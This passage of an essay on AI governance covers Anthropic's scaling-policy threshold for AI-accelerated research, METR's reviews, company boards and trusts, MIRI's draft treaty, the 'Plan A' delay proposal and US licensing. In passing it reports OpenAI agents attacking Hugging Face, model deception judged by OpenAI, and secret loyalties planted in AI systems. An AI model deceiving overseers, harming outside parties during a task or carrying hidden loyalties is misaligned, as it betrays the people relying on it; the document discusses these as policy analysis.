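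One argument for the change is that a specialist who sits with the engineers can get something fixed, while a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored. But no single team now sees every risk together, and the people who have to raise the alarm work in the teams that ship the product. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the reorganisation, which shows that someone there could still stop a launch. In August, TNW had proposed another test: whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or somebody else would discover it. A newspaper reported the cancellation first.

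OpenAI's earlier safety teams did not last long. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a "Superalignment" team, which would work out how to control systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in February 2026 the company also broke up a seven-person group charged with promoting its mission of benefiting all humanity. Jan Leike, who used to run Superalignment, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety for "shiny products", though he is not a neutral witness because he left for Anthropic. These closures show that outsiders cannot rely on a newly announced team to exist a year later, but they do not prove that the people moved to other teams do less safety work.

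### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, which Anthropic calls a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company can meet this threshold in two ways:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
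2. Anthropic observes *or expects* AI to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9²) at double the pace.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in the second way, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that version of the share prospectus with two earlier ones. On 26 October the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

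Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the original filing contained little about the risks to everyone other than investors. This is unsurprising, since companies write prospectuses for investors, but it makes a prospectus a poor way to tell the public that AI may be starting to improve itself.

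Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should be able to show.

| Concern | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Complete ambitious security research; find more ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Even teams backed by leading states would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
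| Insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour | Nor would malicious employees with full access; controls should bind even the chief executive |
| The models' goals | Test models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings | Models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

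Anthropic also has to publish reports on this work and submit them to at least one outside reviewer. Because its own plans mostly list activities, rather than results as its recommendations do, it could do everything it plans, find that it still can't show its models are safe, and carry on without breaking the policy. Some of the work was also well advanced before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it met a goal for finding ways round its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic kept those promises, but doing so early meant that the threshold required less new work when it came.

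The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a comparable model can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless, the situation Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

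It is also unclear whether these commitments apply yet. They concern models that have crossed the threshold or will do so imminently, and Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, has crossed it. The company told investors it was still working out the implications. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic said in the 2 November version that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it might change the policy to preserve human control. Such a change could limit what Anthropic builds, which its present plans don't do, but the company would have a strong motive to interpret the new rule narrowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals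 if it fails.

### Eleven days short of double

Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months earlier. In its August risk report, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR, which read the private version, agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by that date. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

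According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic also admitted in the private report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". But its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as Anthropic, lean towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then. The public statement was therefore probably true, but it was misleading because it gave a definite answer to a question that the company privately considered close and that its obligations depended on. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

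METR (2026) had been harsher in May about Anthropic's previous report, published in February. It thought Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because a small staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR then spent eleven weeks on a fuller investigation, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its estimate that progress had roughly doubled is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate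 other AI developers".

That is a respectable reason, since publishing methods for faster progress could make the race more dangerous. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose each deletion serves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises the company for giving METR so much access and suggests that Congress should see the full report. Legislators could then check the evidence without giving it to competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the full report, thought the public part was already enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold, four days before the company said so.

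Outside reviewers have also worked on terms the company set. When METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, Anthropic had the right to veto or censor the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic did neither and that METR changed none of its conclusions. They expected different terms in future. That would be an improvement, because the public cannot rely on hearing bad news from a reviewer the company can silence.

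Anthropic does publish some embarrassing facts. In the August report it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in the automatic filters meant to stop people using its models for chemical or biological weapons, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Tied to the mast

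Anthropic promised more in earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* than it does now. In the 2024 version, it kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In an earlier version, it also promised that if a model needed safeguards it could not put in place at once, it would promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The February 2026 rewrite replaced the general commitment with the company's own plans and its recommendations for everyone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

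The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's policy defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that people had understood the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but points out that the company could always revise the policy. A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

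In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can safely hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders the crew to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The plan works because the crew controls the ropes. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can change its policy after only consulting the trust that is supposed to oversee the company.

Revisions have both strengthened and weakened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. But in May 2025 the company had stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, and in July 2026 it specified that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the research threshold, even if AI had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The July change took effect a week before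 the date the August report assessed. Anthropic's explanation, that it wanted to capture only the start of runaway improvement, is reasonable, and the company later declared the threshold met under the narrower definition.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 contains a similar exception. It lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

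Companies need some freedom to revise their rules, because nobody understood the technology well when they wrote them. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that models with an early ability to copy themselves did not need the strict safeguards it had planned. But a developer can also revise a sound rule when following it becomes expensive. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which a long pause would make very hard to pay for. Its present leaders may be willing to bear that cost, but their successors could withdraw any promise to pause. The people at risk would have no say in that decision, so in Pettit's terms they would have a kind master instead of freedom.

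### Boards, charters and trusts

Some companies have tried to give others the power to restrain them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its board later controlled a profit-making subsidiary. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not uphold the decision against employees and investors who wanted him back.

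In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the arrangement the attorneys general accepted that October, the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee could halt a release. This is one of the few restraints that OpenAI cannot cancel on its own, because state officials can enforce the conditions. But at the time nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

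Anthropic is a Delaware public-benefit corporation (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026, cover). Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. They may put safety before profit, but are not required to in any particular case. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a bystander endangered by a model cannot. A company can also give up its public-benefit status. Musk's xAI started as a public-benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024, but this became widely known only when CNBC reported it more than a year later.

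Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose directors. Mowshowitz finds that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The assessment needs approval from both the board and the trust only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that its rivals are dangerous anyway. This requirement is a useful check on the excuse that someone else will do it, but it is no stronger than the trust.

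### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire their first auditors before there is a common standard to audit against.

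The Accord improves on a company's own policy in one respect, because the government now expects several competitors to take the same steps by the same date. But OpenAI's history shows that forming a safety team is easier than keeping one or giving it power. Outside auditors can be more independent, depending largely on who chooses and pays them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Congress then put the auditors of listed companies under a public oversight board. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed an inconvenient auditor would break its commitment but not necessarily the law.

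### Which charge of hubris fits

The evidence for overconfidence, which does not bear on the charge of overreach, is mixed. Developers have cancelled a flagship model and invited METR to look for faults, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected their methods to work perfectly. But OpenAI took months to notice what its agents were doing, and Anthropic missed both the gap in its filters and an acceleration in its own research. These cases suggest that the companies have trusted too much in their ability to notice problems, which is worrying because their plans depend on noticing them in time. The companies responded with tighter security and franker warnings, so they do not fit the worst form of overconfidence, in which people never learn from a failed forecast.

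The objection that developers appointed themselves to make these decisions has much stronger support. Anthropic decided what would count as dangerous acceleration, when it had reached that point and how much of the evidence the public could see. OpenAI decided how much deception was too much. The developers can reply that somebody has to make these decisions until there is a law. That is a fair defence of deciding carefully in the meantime, but it gives them no authority over the people they put at risk. OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but if it had released the model, those people could not have overruled it.

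## Whether preventing superintelligence would itself concentrate power

A government could overrule an AI company on behalf of the people the company endangers. To do this reliably, it would have to know what the world's largest computers are doing and be able to punish anyone who used them for a forbidden purpose. Officials could use those powers for other purposes. But if governments don't restrict developers, one developer may get far enough ahead to take control of everyone else. And a state that built superintelligence itself, to keep it out of private hands, might have both the superintelligence and the surveillance needed to suppress rivals.

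People who oppose superintelligence because they think nobody should hold so much power need a way to prevent it that does not give someone else comparable power.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the best-known case for strong enforcement. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

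His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
2. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
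3. People and governments have very varied motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He uses "devastation" to mean something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

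Bostrom sees little hope of stopping all invention or changing human motives, so he turns to policing and global governance. His most extreme example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. States might have to build such a system in advance, because they might have only days to react to a dangerous discovery. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

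Unlike the easy bomb, superintelligence can so far be pursued only by a few rich organisations, and they do so because they have strong incentives, not because they want to destroy anything. Bostrom doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help with dangers of this sort, and thinks it might even make conflict between states worse. Preventing them requires the ability to make powerful states and organisations keep an agreement. His argument therefore supports inspecting data centres much more than making citizens wear cameras.

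That could change as training takes less computing power. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If the trend continued, keeping the same control over what people could train would require lowering that limit to less than one chip within three years (16/3³ ≈ 0.6). Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the paper calls morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The treaty would instead ban research into better algorithms, so it could leave people's own computers alone only by restricting what scientists may study.

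### The liberal reply

Some critics dispute Bostrom's premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technological development will continue. The first point offers little reassurance about superintelligence, because a developer could cause a catastrophe with it unintentionally. The second helps supporters of a halt, who want to interrupt one line of development. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom suggests, and warns against relying too much on governance.

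*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats surveillance and totalitarianism as enormous risks themselves, and accuses Bostrom of offering a one-size-fits-all solution. A reader objected that Bostrom discusses these risks himself, and the author admitted to some sloppy wording. Bostrom claims only that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger enforcement, one that other reasons may outweigh. He mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

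The liberal objection is still serious. Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be satisfactory for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose safety on the rest of the world, and that the power to do so need not be fully legitimate. But a permanent world tyranny is also an existential catastrophe, so the two dangers have to be weighed against each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcement cut the risk of AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 2. It would be worth having if it added three percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny, but not if it added nine. Nobody can measure either figure, but the design of the enforcement clearly affects the risk of tyranny. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent parties give permission, and that shows each official no more information than the job requires.

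### Who would hold the power

| Arrangement | Who gains power | What could check them |
|---|---|---|
| No special controls | The leading developer | Rivals and ordinary law, while the lead is small |
| Treaty ban | The governments that run it, mainly the United States and China | Each other's inspectors; narrow limits on what they may inspect |
| State monopoly | The head of government and the project's managers | Legislature and courts, if they know enough |
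| Licensing | The regulator, and companies big enough to comply | Published standards, appeals, elections |
| Slow development by many | The same two governments at first, then companies and countries that catch up | Open research, mutual inspection, competition |

Under MIRI's draft treaty, an Executive Council would run the ban. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit other powerful states later. Membership would be kept small so that the rules could change quickly. Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations, and anyone using more than 10²² would need approval. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models on the scale of some existing ones. Governments would also interview AI researchers and encourage whistleblowers, which is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people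 have the relevant skills. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face diplomacy and sanctions first, and then possibly attempts to disrupt its project.

The drafters respond to the worry that governments could abuse these powers by saying that between one and ten people might control a private company's superintelligence. This is a good reply, because officials who misuse chip inspections still depend on soldiers and taxpayers, whereas the owners of an obedient superintelligence might not. The council is harder to defend, because two governments, one of which its own citizens cannot vote out, would decide for everybody when the ban should end. Other countries could vote on lifting the ban without slowing its enforcement.

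A state monopoly would go further. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans meant to keep their bombs until the controls were working. A national monopoly on superintelligence would be easier to set up, and would end the commercial race within that country. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that no American president could realistically use the nuclear arsenal to become dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. The survival of democracies under a government monopoly on the bomb is therefore weak evidence that they would survive one on superintelligence. Secrecy would further weaken the usual checks on government.

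The opposite approach is to let anyone download and run the most capable models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* says that open models encourage innovation and prevent power from concentrating, but require strong defences against misuse. That trade-off is reasonable for present systems but would be very bad for a superintelligence that nobody could control, because each copy could independently cause a disaster.

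### The plan to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own answer, a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
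2. They track down existing chips, and expect to find about 98.5 per cent of them.
3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.
4. They set a common ceiling on what AI may be able to do, and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI as good as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they are very sure that these systems are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes only after that.

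Each country would regulate its own companies, so there would be no world regulator. Developers would have to publish nearly all their research, or "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*. Companies in several countries could then catch up, and none would have an army of machines that nobody else could match. If the deal collapsed, both sides would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the race would not restart at a higher speed.

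*Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would also make it much harder to insert secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies depend on, where they could help someone stage a coup. But the post says that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead. It therefore predicts a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

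The planners prefer delay to a permanent ban because they expect any deal to decay. Alexander notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that whoever hid the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might build something dangerous after a decade or so. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. Soares sees the plan's main value as the evidence it would produce, which could persuade leaders to shut everything down. The planners put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette, though he thinks every alternative is worse.

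A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, examines how the plan would distribute power. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job, but American regulators think it is too dangerous. The president calls Xi Jinping, and after threats and shouting on both sides, they agree that both countries will ban it. The critic objects that treaties normally give states a procedure for settling disputes without relying on threats. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman asks who would set the ceilings, inspect sites linked to the military and keep the technological lead. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks people at risk should have a say.

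The same critic is alarmed that a government could read almost everything if people run their businesses and political campaigns with AI and inspectors have physical access to the machines. The plan guarantees some AI use without stored records, but by the critic's count only on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, while it allows the equivalent of 100 billion without that guarantee. It also bans releasing new advanced models, so people couldn't run them on their own computers. One of the planners replied that Plan A would still work without that ban and with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse if fewer companies and countries had the best AI.

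Another participant in the discussion pointed out that whoever can carry out Plan A can also carry it out without its privacy protections. Every arrangement in the table has this problem, and good intentions don't solve it. Independent courts would help, as would hardware that physically limits what inspectors can see. Mowshowitz, who does not endorse the plan as written, is right that controls on computing are not automatically authoritarian, since governments already inspect nuclear plants without reading anybody's letters. The comparison would be weaker if people did most of their thinking with the help of the machines under inspection.

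The last step is the hardest to accept as legitimate. An aligned AI with the final say over nuclear weapons could stop a president from launching them in a coup. But people might be unable to take that power back, and Leo's rule against entrusting irreversible decisions to machines would forbid the arrangement even if it worked.

### What happened when Washington intervened

Licensing leaves development to companies but requires them to get permission. The United States came close to it in 2026 without passing a law. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at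 the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is licensing in practice.

In this episode, one department stopped a leading AI company for nearly three weeks, using an existing law and no new surveillance, which undermines the claim that nobody can. It was an easy case because Anthropic is American and its models were already on sale. Withdrawing a product also does not stop a company from training the next one.

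It also shows how a licensing system can go wrong. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published standards, the public cannot tell whether officials are holding a model back because it is dangerous or because they dislike the company.

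The suspicion is plausible, given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. TNW's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk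 Designation Upheld* (2026).

The government's position has some merit, because a company that nobody elected should not decide how a democracy defends itself, and critics of self-appointed developers can hardly object when elected officials overrule one. But Anthropic was refusing to help with two of the things that would make a takeover easier. If the officials who license AI also want to buy it for surveillance, they can make a company's licence depend on its cooperation. A licensing law should therefore separate the regulator from the government agencies that buy AI, and give companies a quick appeal to a court. The split rulings suggest that courts can restrain the government but should not be the only safeguard.

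Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals in Congress, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) covers a fourth. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Let the government block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal |
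| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies; allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits; pause advanced AI development; create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September |

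The first three would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which acted against Anthropic in June. They would leave stronger state laws in force, preserving a check outside Washington. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027.

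The Sanders and Casar bill is the only one of the four that would forbid superintelligence outright. Its list of precursor traits is a weakness. If the list covers systems already in use, as Reason maintains, officials could choose whom to prosecute. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would give officials less discretion over ordinary products, but they would have to inspect companies' research to enforce it. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. Democrats, who will then control both houses, would have to reintroduce them and would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

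### Does talk of superintelligence serve the companies?

Some critics think this discussion helps the developers. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it. He argues that by presenting themselves as reluctant guardians against a catastrophe, they justify vast investment, light regulation and leaving the decisions to a few experts. He also thinks that executives manufacture a sense of inevitability, and that when they say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". Meanwhile, in his view, the public pays less attention to warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm controls, or to the people who view violent material all day to train content filters.

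Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, agrees that superintelligence is a distraction. But while O'Sullivan thinks the companies are after profit, Newport, who has talked to people connected with them, believes that many are sincere and that this makes them more dangerous. People who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do, and he blames this attitude for the attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He wants outside intervention, even though he is sure that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence.

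David Sacks criticized Amodei's November proposals as regulatory capture, which is almost the reverse of O'Sullivan's charge. O'Sullivan thinks talk of catastrophe helps companies escape rules, while Sacks thinks it helps them obtain rules that suit them. Both could be right about different rules. Licensing may protect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because it can afford auditors and lawyers that a small competitor cannot, but weak regulation can also protect a market leader.

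The charge fits some proposals much better than others. MIRI's treaty would forbid the companies' next models, and Plan A would make them publish their most valuable secrets. Neither seems likely to help their business, and Amodei, who wants regulation, rejects a pause. O'Sullivan's own remedies also resemble those of people who fear extinction. He suggests that developers could be required to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Someone can support both measures without deciding whether superintelligence is coming.

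Newport's confidence that superintelligence is not coming looks less secure than when he wrote on 10 September. He called self-improving AI a "rhetorical crutch" before METR estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of computation. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that an expert who had worked on the problem for years said the proof contained a completely new construction. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) found that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, although the network had no active defenders and the models' safeguards were off.

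Other results favour the sceptics. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. The abilities of present systems are therefore very uneven, and nobody knows whether the gaps will last. This uncertainty is enough to reject Newport's claim that the companies cannot succeed, but it does not show that they will.

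Several of the critics' points hold whether or not superintelligence arrives. Companies raise money on the promise of superintelligence, so outsiders should check their forecasts, as METR has begun to do. Inevitability is a poor excuse for building it when a government department could take a company's best models off the market in June. Newport is right that reckless experiments can do damage even if they never lead to superintelligence. O'Sullivan's complaint about neglected harms also applies to the proposed remedies, because a ban on superintelligence would not help the warehouse worker who is already managed by software and needs labour laws that cover it.
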